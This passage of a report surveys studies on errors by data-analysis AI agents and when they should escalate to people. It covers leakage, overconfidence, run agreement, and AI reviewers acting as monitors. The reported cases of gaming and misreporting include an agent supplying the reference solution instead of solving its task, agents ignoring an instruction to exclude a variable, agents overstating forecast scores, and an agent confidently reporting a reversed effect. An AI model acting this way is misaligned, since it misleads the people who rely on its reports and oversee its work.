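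In the 17 completed analyses, the median time for an eye to reach good vision was 2.03 or 2.04 years, and the medians for the two other outcomes were just as stable. These analyses include the six that left out the same 184 eyes, about 3% of the group. The detailed results show that a seventh run, in another mode, had the same shortfall (5,794 eyes instead of 5,978). Leaving out those eyes didn't noticeably change the median, so a reviewer who checked only the median would have approved the analysis.

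The researchers' plan mostly fixed this error by stating who belonged in the group. Seven of the eight completed runs that followed it had the right number of eyes. But every run that used the plan's data structure introduced a new error by including the number of injections in the statistical model, although the researchers had told the agent to leave it out and explained why.

Its effect on the results varied. The published hazard ratio was 1.434, so eyes that could read five more letters at the start reached good vision at a 43% higher rate. Four of the eight runs came within 1% of that ratio, and four were 12–15% too low. A 15% shortfall gives a hazard ratio of 1.219, or a 22% higher rate, which is about half the published increase. Comparing results would also not have revealed the wrong formula in the runs that came out right.

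Good plans did not ensure correct code. In the runs where the agent wrote its own plan, the plan with the most precise method led to a script that crashed. The most detailed plan excluded the injection count, but its code included it and gave a hazard ratio of 1.329. The least specific plan produced the right group of eyes and a hazard ratio of 1.427. With nine plans this could be chance, and it doesn't show that vague plans are better. But a person who approves a plan before the run still has to compare it with the code.

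Some results were correct but easy to misread. Several runs reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 per letter of vision, while eye specialists usually count in steps of five letters. Raising 1.075 to the fifth power gives about 1.44, which agrees with the published result. A clinician who missed the change of unit would conclude that vision at the start hardly mattered.

One run shows how an early error can spread to the conclusions. The agent switched from R to Python and split the patients' follow-up time into too many intervals, which produced 83,088 rows instead of 35,949. A measure of how well the statistical model ranks patients rose from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty analysis looked better than the correct one. The agent also reversed the direction of another result. It wrote in its summary that eyes with better vision at the start kept good vision for a shorter time, and called this a paradox.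 Counting the rows would have revealed the first error in seconds.

None of the agents tested the assumptions behind their statistical models until Wu and colleagues told them to. When told, the agents ran the tests in 17 of 18 cases. The published analysis used as the reference had violated one of these assumptions and had not accounted for patients with two treated eyes. An agent that repeated these errors would still have matched the reference, so grading against earlier human work can miss errors that the agent and the original analyst share.

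Wu and colleagues used one model and one dataset, which people had already cleaned. Three repetitions are too few to establish that a step is reliable. The model could output some of the published results from memory, including the correct group size of 5,978, but its code produced 5,794.

### High scores from faulty tests

Predictive models bring a further problem, because a mistake can make their results look better. One such mistake is data leakage, which means building or testing a model with information that it wouldn't have in real use. Suppose the shop wants to predict which orders customers will return, and its data include the date of each refund. A model that uses the refund date will look almost perfect on old orders but be useless for new ones. People make this mistake too, and *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023)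 reports that it affected 294 papers across 17 fields.

SnipVote's *Agentic data science solutions often contain methodological failures* (2026), an AI-written digest, summarises an October study of 220 data-science tasks. Most of the agents' solutions had at least one methodological failure, such as leakage or a badly designed test. This was also true of stronger models and more elaborate agent software. Solutions with leakage tended to have higher accuracy scores. The digest gives no failure rates and doesn't separate serious faults from minor ones, so it doesn't provide an error rate for setting an escalation threshold.

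Leakage and high scores go together because leaking variables improve the score most. *LeakBench* (2026), which audits clinical prediction models, includes one agent that repeatedly adds whichever variable most improves its score, and that agent chose leaking variables. In one test, on a measure where 1 is perfect, an agent's apparent score of 0.28 fell to 0.14 once the leaking variables were removed. The agents that selected these variables are automatic search procedures, not LLMs, so the problem can affect any system that keeps whatever scores best.

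*Not All Data Leakage Is Equal* (2026) compares five kinds of data leakage by running each analysis with and without the leak on the same data. Using the answers or reusing test records directly inflated scores the most and the most consistently. Preparing the training and test data together without using the answers could change scores slightly, sometimes up and sometimes down. Duplicate records inflated the scores of random forests most, while choosing variables with the help of test data did more harm in logistic regression. A reviewer with little time should therefore start by checking how the test data were kept separate.

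Leakage can corrupt an escalation rule as well as a single analysis. If a company sorts tasks by the agent's measured accuracy, a task with leakage will look easy, and the company will leave it with the agent. Raising the required score makes this worse, because solutions with leakage are more likely to pass than those without it.

A clear instruction can prevent much of the problem. In *LLM Agent Performance on Obfuscated Financial Data* (November 2026), agents built forecasts and reported how well they expected the forecasts to perform. The data covered time periods whose outcomes overlapped with those of neighbouring periods. Some agents tested their forecasts on randomly chosen periods, so the test data contained much of what the model had already learned from. In 26 of the 28 runs where this happened, the agent claimed a score more than 0.2 above the actual one. When the prompt told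 agents to keep neighbouring periods apart, none overstated its score by more than 0.049.

Claude Sonnet used the random test in 18 of 35 runs, Claude Opus in five runs and Claude Fable in none. But Fable cost 15 times as much per run as Sonnet. A company could address this error without having a person take over the forecasts, either by paying for the better model or by having an expert write one instruction that applies to every later run.

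Even a sound test can mislead if it covers an unusual period. In the same experiment, 96% of valid runs scored below zero in the practice period, but 98% scored above zero in all four later rounds. A company that tested its agent only in the practice period might have given all the work to people unnecessarily.

A reviewer can also test an agent without knowing the right answer. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science*, by Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, proposes making reasonable changes to the data to see whether the agent can distinguish a real pattern from noise. For instance, the shop could shuffle the record of which orders were returned, breaking any link between returns and products. If the agent still reported a strong link, its method would be faulty.

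### Where in the analysis errors begin

These cases involve mistakes at many points, from choosing files to interpreting a result. *AgenticDataBench*, a benchmark published in July 2026, sorts failures into ten categories. The largest share came from analysis (checking data, summarising them and calculating statistics), even though agents used other skills more often.

The stage where agents fail depends on the kind of work. In *AgenticDataBench*, agents on marketing tasks often ran out of time because they kept reloading files of about one gigabyte. Loan tasks had only two tables, but agents failed at building the models. A company can fix the marketing problem with more computing time or better code for loading files. The loan tasks need someone who understands credit models, even though they would seem easier if judged by the number of files.

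An overall score can be misleading, so a company should test an agent on each stage of an analysis. *LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (2025), a survey, cites a benchmark in which older agents succeeded at 57% of data-loading tasks but only 3.9% of the transformations that followed. Current agents do much better. The survey also cites a benchmark in which up to 27% of failures came from code that silently altered the data it was working on, even when the final output was correct. If the shop's agent deletes unshipped orders from its working table to answer one question, its answer to the next question, about all orders, will be too low.

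Testing stages separately may overstate how well an agent will do on a whole analysis. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (2026), agents used simpler methods when they had to complete the whole analysis than when they had only one stage. They trained models for less time and left out useful steps. So if an agent succeeds at each of five stages 95% of the time in separate tests, its chance of completing all five may be lower than the 77% that comes from multiplying those rates.

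In six of the same study's eight trials, the agent did not submit its best solution, and in four it submitted one that was worse than its first. Looking at charts of intermediate results often didn't help, because the agent sometimes missed a visible problem and sometimes noticed it but dismissed it. A person could recover better work by comparing the first, best and final versions, without redoing any of it.

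Agents can also solve the wrong problem. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a task that required a model to learn a mathematical relationship from data. The agent found a way to supply the reference solution instead, so it never trained a model or read the training data. In another task, the agent correctly identified the case that lowered its score most, then worked on a different one. More code checks would not have corrected either decision.

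The original mistake can be hard to find because its effects often appear several steps later. *Towards Reliable AI Data Scientists* (2026) explains that even a visible failure may be only a symptom of an earlier problem. The table gives the quickest useful check for some of the errors described above.

| Stage | Error | What the reader sees | A quick check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding data | Only the newest release | A valid file | List the periods covered |
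| Choosing cases | 184 eyes left out | A nearly unchanged median | Count cases at the boundary |
| Preparing data | Follow-up split too finely | A better accuracy measure | Compare row counts |
| Fitting the model | Injection count included | A believable effect | Compare the formula with the plan |
| Testing a forecast | Neighbouring periods mixed | A high score | Check how the data were split |
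| Interpreting | Direction of an effect reversed | A confident explanation | Ask a specialist whether it makes sense |

Most of these checks take minutes, but they require different knowledge. Software can compare row counts, while only someone who knows eye disease is likely to question the reversed effect. A difficulty tier labels the whole task and doesn't show who should check it. For a hard task with one weak stage, it may be cheaper to have a specialist do or review that stage and leave the rest to the agent.

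An agent can also refer cases to a person based on what the data contains. One agent in *LeakBench* refers the 16.8% of cases that contain medical codes it has never seen, handles the rest itself, and passes the audit. The benchmark requires agents to handle at least 80% of cases, because otherwise an agent could improve its results by referring every difficult case.

### Errors that repeat and errors that change

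An error that repeats across runs needs a different response from one that changes with each run. The eye-clinic runs repeatedly left out the same 184 eyes. By contrast, *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026), which had agents reuse published brain data, found that agents often made different kinds of mistakes on different attempts at the same task. Few of these mistakes were simple failures to run. Some came from using an unsuitable procedure and others from misunderstanding what the data meant.

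A single group of runs can contain both errors that vary between runs and omissions that all the runs share. In the statistics contest, the weighting scripts went wrong in different ways and by very different amounts, but none of the 20 scripts tried Bayesian additive regression trees, a method that has consistently done well on this type of problem. Comparing several scripts would have shown that their results differed, but not that they had all omitted this method.

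Once a person understands a repeated error, one correction can prevent it in later runs. Suppose an agent has the medium tier's 88% success rate, and half of its errors come from always using the wrong boundary for a group. An expert finds the cause and writes an instruction to fix it, at ten times the cost of an ordinary takeover. If the instruction works, the success rate rises to 94%. If each error also costs as much as ten takeovers, the company saves 0.6 of a takeover's cost per task compared with accepting the old answers, and recovers the cost of the expert's work after 17 tasks.

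The correction also changes who should do the work. Before the correction, the agent's 88% is below the earlier 90% cut-off, so a person should take over if the only alternative is to accept its answers. Afterwards, the agent reaches 94% and can keep handling this tier of tasks. If all the errors differed from run to run, the same effort might remove only one of them, and the company would still need people to review or take over the tasks.

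For the more varied errors, *Neurodata Without Boredom* recommends that data publishers include working code that shows how to load and interpret their data. They could also provide expected statistics for agents to check their results against. The shop could similarly give its agent a tested program for one month's data, along with the correct total. That would help the agent calculate a new month's total, but not answer a question about delivery times.

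### Whether software can find the errors

Silent errors may become less of a problem if other AI systems can detect them. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested AI reviewers on papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. The best models found five in six by February 2026, and Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in July. The cost of finding half of the errors fell by a factor of about 90 in a year.

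If software performed this well on a company's analyses, it would remove much of the need for takeover. Suppose it cost almost nothing, caught 99% of wrong answers and raised no false alarms, and people redid every task it flagged. For the hard tier, where the agent is right 60% of the time, the expected cost would be:

0.4 × (0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 10) ≈ 0.44

This is less than half the cost of having people do every hard task. If the software also wrongly flagged 20% of the correct answers, the cost would rise to about 0.56. The agent would then attempt even the hard tasks first, and people would redo only the flagged ones.

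The 99% result comes from papers that each had one known error of a type in the benchmark's catalogue. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott also tested papers with two errors, but not yet with all the newest models, and they measured false alarms with an older model. A company's errors may depend on facts that no report contains, such as the shop's habit of sending large orders in two parcels.

Human experts still find many faults in finished AI work. On 3 December 2026, EconoTimes' *Carnegie Mellon Researchers Find Integrity Problems in 114 AI Research Papers* reported an assessment of 135 papers written by nine AI agents. It found integrity defects in 114 (84%), and no paper met all the scientists' criteria. Only three of the nine agents produced any paper that passed the integrity review. These were complete research papers, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary business questions, but the findings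 point to the limits of checking only a final manuscript.

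## Whether an agent can tell when to hand over

Reviewing every analysis takes time, so it would help if the agent handed a person the ones it is likely to get wrong. To do that, it needs a good estimate of its chance of being right and a cut-off that reflects how serious an error would be. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested language models on both.

### Eight models choose between acting and escalating

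The eight models came from four families, two from each. They were tested on four datasets of recorded human decisions. Depending on the dataset, a model predicted whether a guest would cancel a hotel booking, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would call a Wikipedia comment toxic, or which of two films a viewer would rate higher. It was then shown its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person.

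In the main runs, the prompt gave the accuracy of a simple rule for cases of that kind, for example that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. By comparing cases where the rule's accuracy differed, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju could see how reliable a prediction had to be before a model acted on it.

They estimated each model's implicit threshold by fitting a straight line to its escalation rates and finding the stated accuracy at which the line crosses 50%. For example, if a model escalates 80% of cases when the stated accuracy is 60% and 20% when it is 90%, the line crosses 50% at an accuracy of 75%.

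The implicit thresholds ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to more than 100% for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. A value above 100% means that the line for the escalation rate stays above 50% even for predictions that are always right. GPT-5-nano's threshold was 91%, although it got the same instructions as GPT-5-mini. Under the cost rule, a threshold of 53% suits errors that cost about twice as much as a person's work, and 91% suits errors that cost 11 times as much. Switching between these two models could therefore greatly change the share of a company's work that goes to people. Neither model size nor model family predicted the threshold. Some models' escalation rates also rose and fell irregularly with accuracy, so a single threshold describes their behavior only roughly.

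DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the signal and measuring how often the model escalated. If the model in the example now escalates 40% of cases, as it did when the stated accuracy was 80%, they take its self-estimate to be 80%. This method assumes that removing the signal doesn't change the model's caution in any other way.

Models were overconfident by this measure in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case (66%). A model's average self-estimate could hide large errors. GPT-5-mini's average self-estimate was 80%, close to its actual accuracy of 78%, but its estimates for individual groups of cases were up to 38 points too low on loans and up to 27 points too high on toxic comments.

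### Stating the costs and allowing time to reason

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two models that acting on a wrong answer is four times as bad as escalating, which means a model should escalate when its answer has less than a 75% chance of being right. They also let the models reason for longer. The table shows how often each model made the better choice by that standard.

| Prompt | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
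|---|---|---|
| Signal only | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| With costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| With more reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| With both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

For Qwen, neither change helped much alone. With reasoning, Qwen made more accurate predictions but escalated less and acted on too many of them. Even with both changes, it made the worse choice about one time in five. The reasoning runs used only 50 scenarios per condition, compared with 250 in the other runs.

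Fine-tuning worked better. The researchers trained Qwen on worked examples of reading the accuracy from the signal, multiplying the error rate by the cost ratio and comparing the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose the option with the lower expected cost almost every time, even on the film dataset, which was not in its training data.

When the researchers removed the signal, accuracy fell to about 84%. Training had taught the model to apply the cost rule but not to judge its own work, so it still did the arithmetic correctly but made up the accuracy figure it used, usually 75–85%. When an error cost four times as much as escalating, the ratio at which the exact accuracy matters most, the model was right only 48–68% of the time.

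All of these tasks were binary predictions with a known cost ratio, and the signal gave the accuracy. A data analyst rarely has an accuracy figure for a new question. If a company has one from past audits of similar tasks, a line of code can compare it with the cut-off and make the decision without a language model. It is harder to estimate the chance that a particular analysis is right.

### How to measure a routing signal

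A routing signal is anything observable that helps with this estimate, such as the agent's stated confidence. To judge a signal, a company needs past answers that people have graded. Suppose the shop's agent has given ten answers, of which seven are right. The table ranks them by stated confidence. If the company accepts every answer down to a given row without review, coverage is the share of answers it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them.

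| Rank | Stated confidence | Answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | Right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 98% | Right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 97% | Right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 96% | Wrong | 40% | 25% |
| 5 | 95% | Right | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 93% | Right | 60% | 17% |
| 7 | 92% | Right | 70% | 14% |
| 8 | 90% | Wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 88% | Right | 90% | 22% |
| 10 | 85% | Wrong | 100% | 30% |

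Plotting the last two columns against each other gives a risk-coverage curve. The best cutoff depends on how much an error costs compared with having a person answer a question. If an error costs ten times as much, the company should accept the top three answers and have people do the other seven, at a total cost equal to seven human answers. If an error costs only three times as much, it should accept the top seven, at a total cost equal to six.

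The area under the curve summarises the whole ranking, and lower is better. Here the average selective risk over the ten rows is 15%, while a random order would average 30%. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) compares two kinds of method by their risk at the same coverage. This is fairer than comparing accuracy alone, because a method can look accurate by answering fewer questions.

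Another common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer ranks above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Seven right and three wrong answers make 21 pairs. The right answer ranks higher in 16 of them, so the AUROC is 16/21, or about 0.76.

A signal can rank answers well and still be badly calibrated. The agent's average confidence in this example is 93%, but it is right 70% of the time. Subtracting 23 points from every score would correct the average but leave the ranking and the AUROC unchanged. Conversely, a constant score equal to the overall accuracy is perfectly calibrated but does not show which answers are more likely to be right, as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out.

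### Stated confidence

Agents can produce several kinds of signal, and each one is blind to certain errors.

| Signal | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Errors on questions where the model expresses doubt | Confident errors |
| Agreement between runs | Errors that change from run to run | Errors that every run repeats |
| Automatic checks | Faults that somebody wrote a check for | All other faults |
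| A second model as reviewer | Errors visible in the code, data or report | Errors that both models would make |
| Failed attempts | Crashes and dead ends | Silent errors |
| Length of run | Unusual amounts of rework | Quick wrong answers |

Asking the agent how sure it is takes almost no extra work. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, tried this with five models on 2,000 questions about Wikipedia tables. GPT-4o stated an average confidence of 99.5% and was right 76.2% of the time. Its AUROC was 0.52, so its confidence barely indicated which answers were wrong. The other models were overconfident by 23 to 30 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Flash's confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better than the other models' did (AUROC 0.81), so a company should test stated confidence on the model it uses.

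Recalibration can't fix a confidence signal that ranks answers badly. For Llama 3.3 70B, standard recalibration methods cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.315 to below 0.05, but the AUROC, which measures this ranking, stayed at 0.52. Adding features of the task, mainly the complexity of the question and the size of the table, raised the AUROC to 0.62. That is still weak, but the improvement supports combining a confidence signal for each case with a measure of task difficulty.

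Newer models still make confident errors. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models from six companies, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models' confidence was above 80% for 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) and below 50% for only 15. A rule that accepted every answer with confidence above 80% would have accepted most of these errors.

An agent's estimate of its own success also depends on when and how it is asked. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) asked agents for their chance of success before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded only 22% of the time. Estimates made before the work tended to separate successes from failures better than those from a standard review afterwards, although the difference was not always significant. The best-calibrated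 estimates came from a prompt that told the model to look for bugs.

Running code may reduce overconfidence. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that agents became more overconfident when they used web search and less overconfident when they used a code interpreter, which gives them definite feedback. The interpreter gives no such feedback on silent errors, such as the shop's March total.

### Agreement between repeated runs

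If an agent gives different answers to the same request, at least one of them is wrong. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, ran four models ten times on each of 200 questions that required searching several paragraphs. The table shows what happens if a company accepts an answer only when three runs agree.

| Model | Accuracy of one run | Accuracy when three agree | Coverage |
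|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Agreement between runs also separated correct from incorrect answers better than stated confidence did for the three models on which Mehta compared them, with an AUROC of 0.65–0.74 against 0.48–0.55. Taking the majority answer raised accuracy by two points at most. Comparing runs is therefore more useful for choosing which questions to escalate than for choosing the answer.

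Even so, accuracy of 87–88% is below a 90% cut-off. Suppose again that an error costs 10 and having a person answer a question costs 1. With Sonnet 4.5, people would answer the 38.2% of questions on which the runs disagree, and 12.2% of the accepted answers would be wrong. The average cost per question would be about 1.14, compared with 1.85 for accepting every answer and 1 for having people answer every question. Handing over when the runs disagree removes much of the cost of errors but doesn't yet justify using the agent, even before counting the cost of running it three times.

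The runs share most of the remaining errors, as when several eye-disease analyses left out the same 184 eyes. Mehta found that 61% of Sonnet 4.5's errors came on questions where its runs followed the same one or two paths, compared with 25% of Llama's. A more consistent agent can therefore be harder to monitor by checking whether its runs agree. Some of these errors were correct answers that the automatic grader rejected, such as "Pasek and Paul" when the expected answer was "Pasek & Paul".

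Reasoning may make errors harder to detect by repeating a run, because it makes wrong answers more likely to match. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one mathematics test, the chance of a match rose from 30% to 49%. However, the models made fewer errors when they reasoned.

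*Proxy Confidence* (2026) found the same limit in agents that call software tools. As a model's repeated outputs became more unanimous, their agreement lost its value for distinguishing right calls from wrong ones.

Using a different model for the second run only partly solves this. In *Confident and Wrong* (2026), four models attempted 50 coding tasks several times each. GPT-5 repeatedly made the same kind of silent error on 19 tasks, and Llama 4 did so on 33. At least three of the four models did this on seven of the tasks.

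Changing the input can expose some errors that repetition misses. Voss gave models the same table in four file formats. When all four answers agreed, more than 85% were right, but when fewer than three agreed, fewer than 40% were. On a harder set of table questions, agreement across formats or repeated runs had an AUROC of 0.78–0.86, compared with 0.42–0.76 for stated confidence and self-checking. However, the shop's shipments table would contain the second parcel in every format, so this test would not reveal the duplicated order.

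Rewolinski and colleagues made larger changes, such as renaming columns or adding a leading remark to the prompt. They asked GPT-5.2-Codex a yes-or-no question about each of 11 datasets and had it rate the evidence for "yes" from 0 to 100. They ran it 100 times on each real dataset with such changes, and 100 times on shuffled data. Only five datasets gave a stable "yes" that the agent clearly distinguished from noise, but a single run could produce a "yes" for any of the 11. Most verdicts settled within five runs, but the three most ambiguous datasets needed far more, so the method takes the most runs on the questions where a company most needs it.

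### Automatic checks and a second reviewer

An automatic check can easily look for a specific fault, such as a join that adds rows. More general checks may test the wrong thing. *SCIRIGOR* (2026) examined whether the claims in an agent's report matched the agent's own results, which they can do even when the results are wrong. This check passed 91.8% of analyses with correct results and 91.0% of those with incorrect ones, so it was almost useless for deciding which to escalate. Comparing charts with results worked somewhat better, flagging about 18% of the incorrect analyses and 3% of the correct ones.

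In the same study, 48% of flawed analyses first went wrong when the agent selected or transformed data. Checks on row counts, units and missing periods test that stage directly, while a check of the final text comes too late to catch a bad input.

The agent can also report hazards in the data, and a company could send any answer with a serious caveat to a person. In *Dual-Axis Benchmark and Preventive Scaffold*, Chen and Arifuzzaman added a planning stage, where Claude Haiku 4.5 listed its goals, inputs and expected outputs before starting, and a checking stage after it finished. The share of hazards it reported rose from 74% to 90%. Most of the improvement in its overall score came from planning and from more tolerant handling of the answer's format, while checking and retrying contributed about 6%.

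Some kinds of hazard still went almost entirely undetected. Without the extra stages, Haiku missed one of 19 problems with units but all 18 cases where a file didn't match its documented format. The system can also flag a task for a person when it runs out of retries, but Chen and Arifuzzaman have not measured whether it flags the right tasks.

A second model can review the whole analysis. The best reviewing models now find nearly all the planted errors in some research papers, but a model that finds errors may still be poor at estimating how far to trust a conclusion. Rewolinski and colleagues tested whether a reviewer could predict an analysis's stability, rather than whether it could find coding mistakes. A supervising agent read each analysis and its code, then predicted how many of 100 reruns would give a more positive answer. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.34 with the actual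 results, and only 0.18 on the shuffled data.

A model reviewing an agent's work should probably see it as somebody else's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models gave some wrong answers a confidence near zero when a user had supplied them, but up to 60% when the answers appeared as the models' own. A fresh session might therefore check the work better than the agent that has just done it.

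It won't supply missing knowledge, though. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites research in which AI judges given no reference answer agreed with experts mainly on questions the judges could answer themselves.

### Failed attempts and length of run

Counting failures works well when the agent can tell that it has failed. In Wang, He and Lu (2026), *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, an agent playing Minecraft asked a person for advice after repeated failures on a subtask. Its success rate on hard tasks rose from 10% to 82%, and the person was involved for 6.3% of the time. On one hard task, raising the limit on failures before the agent asked for help from one to three cut the person's share of the time from nearly 30% to about 10%. With a limit above three, the success rate fell sharply because the agent had often reached a state it couldn't recover from by the time it asked.

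Data analysis gives a clear sign of failure only when the code stops or returns nothing, unlike Minecraft, where a missing tool is an obvious failure. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories* (Wakabayashi and Ogawa, 2026), an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol supervised a script that extracts a measure of optical quality from 203 thin films. The script failed on 20 films. The agent recovered values for 16 of them by making small changes to the settings and withheld values for the other four.

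The agent accepted all 183 values that the script returned. They may all have been correct, but Wakabayashi and Ogawa state that their test doesn't show whether the agent can recognise a wrong value when the script finishes normally. A company that escalates only failed runs would have sent people at most 20 of these cases and left the other 183 unchecked.

Whether a short or a long run is a warning sign depends on the task. Short runs were the warning sign in the tests with damaged identifiers, but long runs were the warning sign for database questions that have no answer. In *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (Song, Ward and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o took an average of 3.35 steps when it made up an answer to such a question and 2.12 when it correctly refused. A limit on run length would need separate testing for each kind of task.

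### Abstention in database querying

Song and colleagues combined several of these signals. They trained two small classifiers that take an agent's reasoning, queries and database results as input. One estimates whether the question can be answered from the database, and the other whether the agent's answer is right. The system can refuse the question before the agent starts, stop the agent partway through or withhold the finished answer.

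They tested it in October 2026 on about 2,100 questions about intensive-care records. With GPT-4o, the accuracy of delivered answers rose from 54% to 69%, while coverage fell from 84% to 55%. Stopping failing runs early also cut the agent's steps by 13%. The GPT-4o-mini results, which include only the check on finished answers, show how much a stricter threshold reduces coverage.

| Required chance of being right | Coverage | Accuracy of delivered answers |
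|---|---|---|
| No check | 84% | 48% |
| 50% | 38% | 73% |
| 80% | 17% | 86% |
| 90% | 3% | 95% |

At a 90% cut-off, the system hands 97 of every 100 questions to a person. This is still the right outcome, because the agent is seldom reliable enough. Both models date from 2024, and a stronger agent would produce more answers worth accepting.

A stronger agent may also be harder to monitor. The classifier had an AUROC of 0.92 for two weak models whose runs were full of visible errors, but only 0.76 for GPT-4o, whose failed runs looked more like its successful ones. The classifier reached 0.71 for GPT-4o from the question alone, so reading the run helped only moderately. Each agent also needs its own classifier, trained on its past runs, so a company that changes models has to collect new data.

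Other researchers estimate confidence from the probabilities that a model assigns to each piece of its query. *Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (2025) compared seven methods and found that ignoring the less informative parts of a query reduced calibration error by up to 16%. Many commercial services don't provide the probabilities this approach requires.

Some systems rank answers by agreement, then use graded questions to choose a threshold that should keep wrong answers to a set limit, such as 10% of all questions. That total includes questions the system declines to answer, which don't count as errors. If the system answers 60% of questions, a 10% limit allows one in six of its answers to be wrong.

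Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) tested this promise on 508 database questions in *Certified Against Which Oracle?*. The usual grading method runs the agent's query and a reference query on one database and compares the results. Two queries with different meanings can return the same table on that database, just as the shop's faulty program would give the right result if every order had one parcel. When two SQL experts graded the answers instead, the error rates were 20.0% for one model and 17.2% for another, above the 10% limit.

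Grading on many test databases was also inaccurate, understating the error rate that experts found for one model and overstating it for the other. Part of the problem is the reference queries, which Liu and colleagues estimate are defective for 17.5% of the questions. A company that sets its threshold using only automatic grades could let through twice as many wrong answers as it intended.

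## How well people do as the fallback: experiments, deployed systems and surveys

Handing an analysis to a person reduces errors only if that person is more likely than the agent to get it right. In the cost rule, the person's error rate h lowers the cut-off for takeover, and in most of the earlier examples h is 5% or less. Decades of research on spreadsheets, which analysts build by hand, suggest that h can be much higher.

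### Errors in analysts' own work

*What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (Panko, 2016) compiles 14 laboratory studies in which 967 people built spreadsheets alone. On average, 3.9% of cells contained an error. Programmers make mistakes at a similar rate, with faults in 1.9% to 3.7% of lines across four large collections of code inspections.

These small rates add up when each figure depends on earlier ones. Suppose an analyst at the shop builds a report whose final total depends on 25 formulas, each with a 3.9% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that at least one formula is wrong is:

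1 − (1 − 0.039)^25 ≈ 63%

The chance of at least one error in 100 formulas is 98%. Even an analyst who gets 1% of formulas wrong has a 22% chance of making at least one error in 25.

Spreadsheets in real use look no better. Panko reports that auditors who spent several days on each of 85 working spreadsheets found errors in 94% of them. The figure depends on how thoroughly auditors look. *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) lists field audits that found errors in only 24% of 367 spreadsheets, but most of the older audits used methods that would miss the majority of errors. The most recent audits on that list found errors in at least 86% of spreadsheets. Pryor (2008) adds in *Correctness is not enough* that auditors define a "significant error" differently. They may also pick spreadsheets they already suspect, or important ones that people have already checked carefully, so their samples could overstate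 or understate the error rate.

Serious errors are much rarer. According to *Sarbanes-Oxley* (2008), two senior spreadsheet auditors separately gave Panko data suggesting that about 5% of spreadsheets contain a "show stopper".

Which of these figures is used for h determines who should do the work. With the earlier costs (1 for a person's work, 10 for an uncaught error), the cut-off is 85% if h is 5%. If h is 94%, the cut-off falls below zero and the agent would keep every task. A company therefore has to define an error the same way for people and agents. On GDP.xlsx, an answer that misses one of 11 criteria fails, and many spreadsheets built by professionals would probably fail too.

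Experts' published work also contains mistakes. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), an AI checker flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 randomly chosen AI research papers. Human researchers confirmed 263 of them, more than four per paper, and considered 86 of those substantive. The true number of mistakes is probably higher, because the checker found only 60% of those the researchers had planted in a separate test. Many of the confirmed mistakes were slips in formulas, tables or cross-references rather than faults in an analysis.

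Choosing a more experienced analyst may help less than expected. *Teaching spreadsheet development using peer audit and self-audit methods for reducing error* (2008) describes an experiment in which error rates did not differ significantly among undergraduates, business students with little spreadsheet experience, and business students with at least 250 hours of it.

Working in groups reduced errors more in some experiments. In one, 86% of spreadsheets built by one person contained an error, compared with 27% of those built by three people together. At the earlier prices, and counting every error as costly, one person's spreadsheet would cost 1 + 8.6 = 9.6 and the group's 3 + 2.7 = 5.7. But the comparison includes only 15 groups of three, and in an earlier experiment pairs had about the same error rate as individuals (78% and 79%).

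People make more errors under pressure. Panko reproduces estimates from a 1983 handbook on human error, in which moderately high stress multiplies a skilled person's error rate by five on tasks that require diagnosis and decisions. An analysis that an agent hands over an hour before a board meeting is likely to be this kind of task.

### Questions with more than one defensible answer

A person's error rate is hard to determine for some questions. In a 2018 study by Silberzahn and colleagues, 29 research teams analysed the same football data to find out whether referees give more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine did not. The teams made different but reasonable choices, such as which other player characteristics to adjust for.

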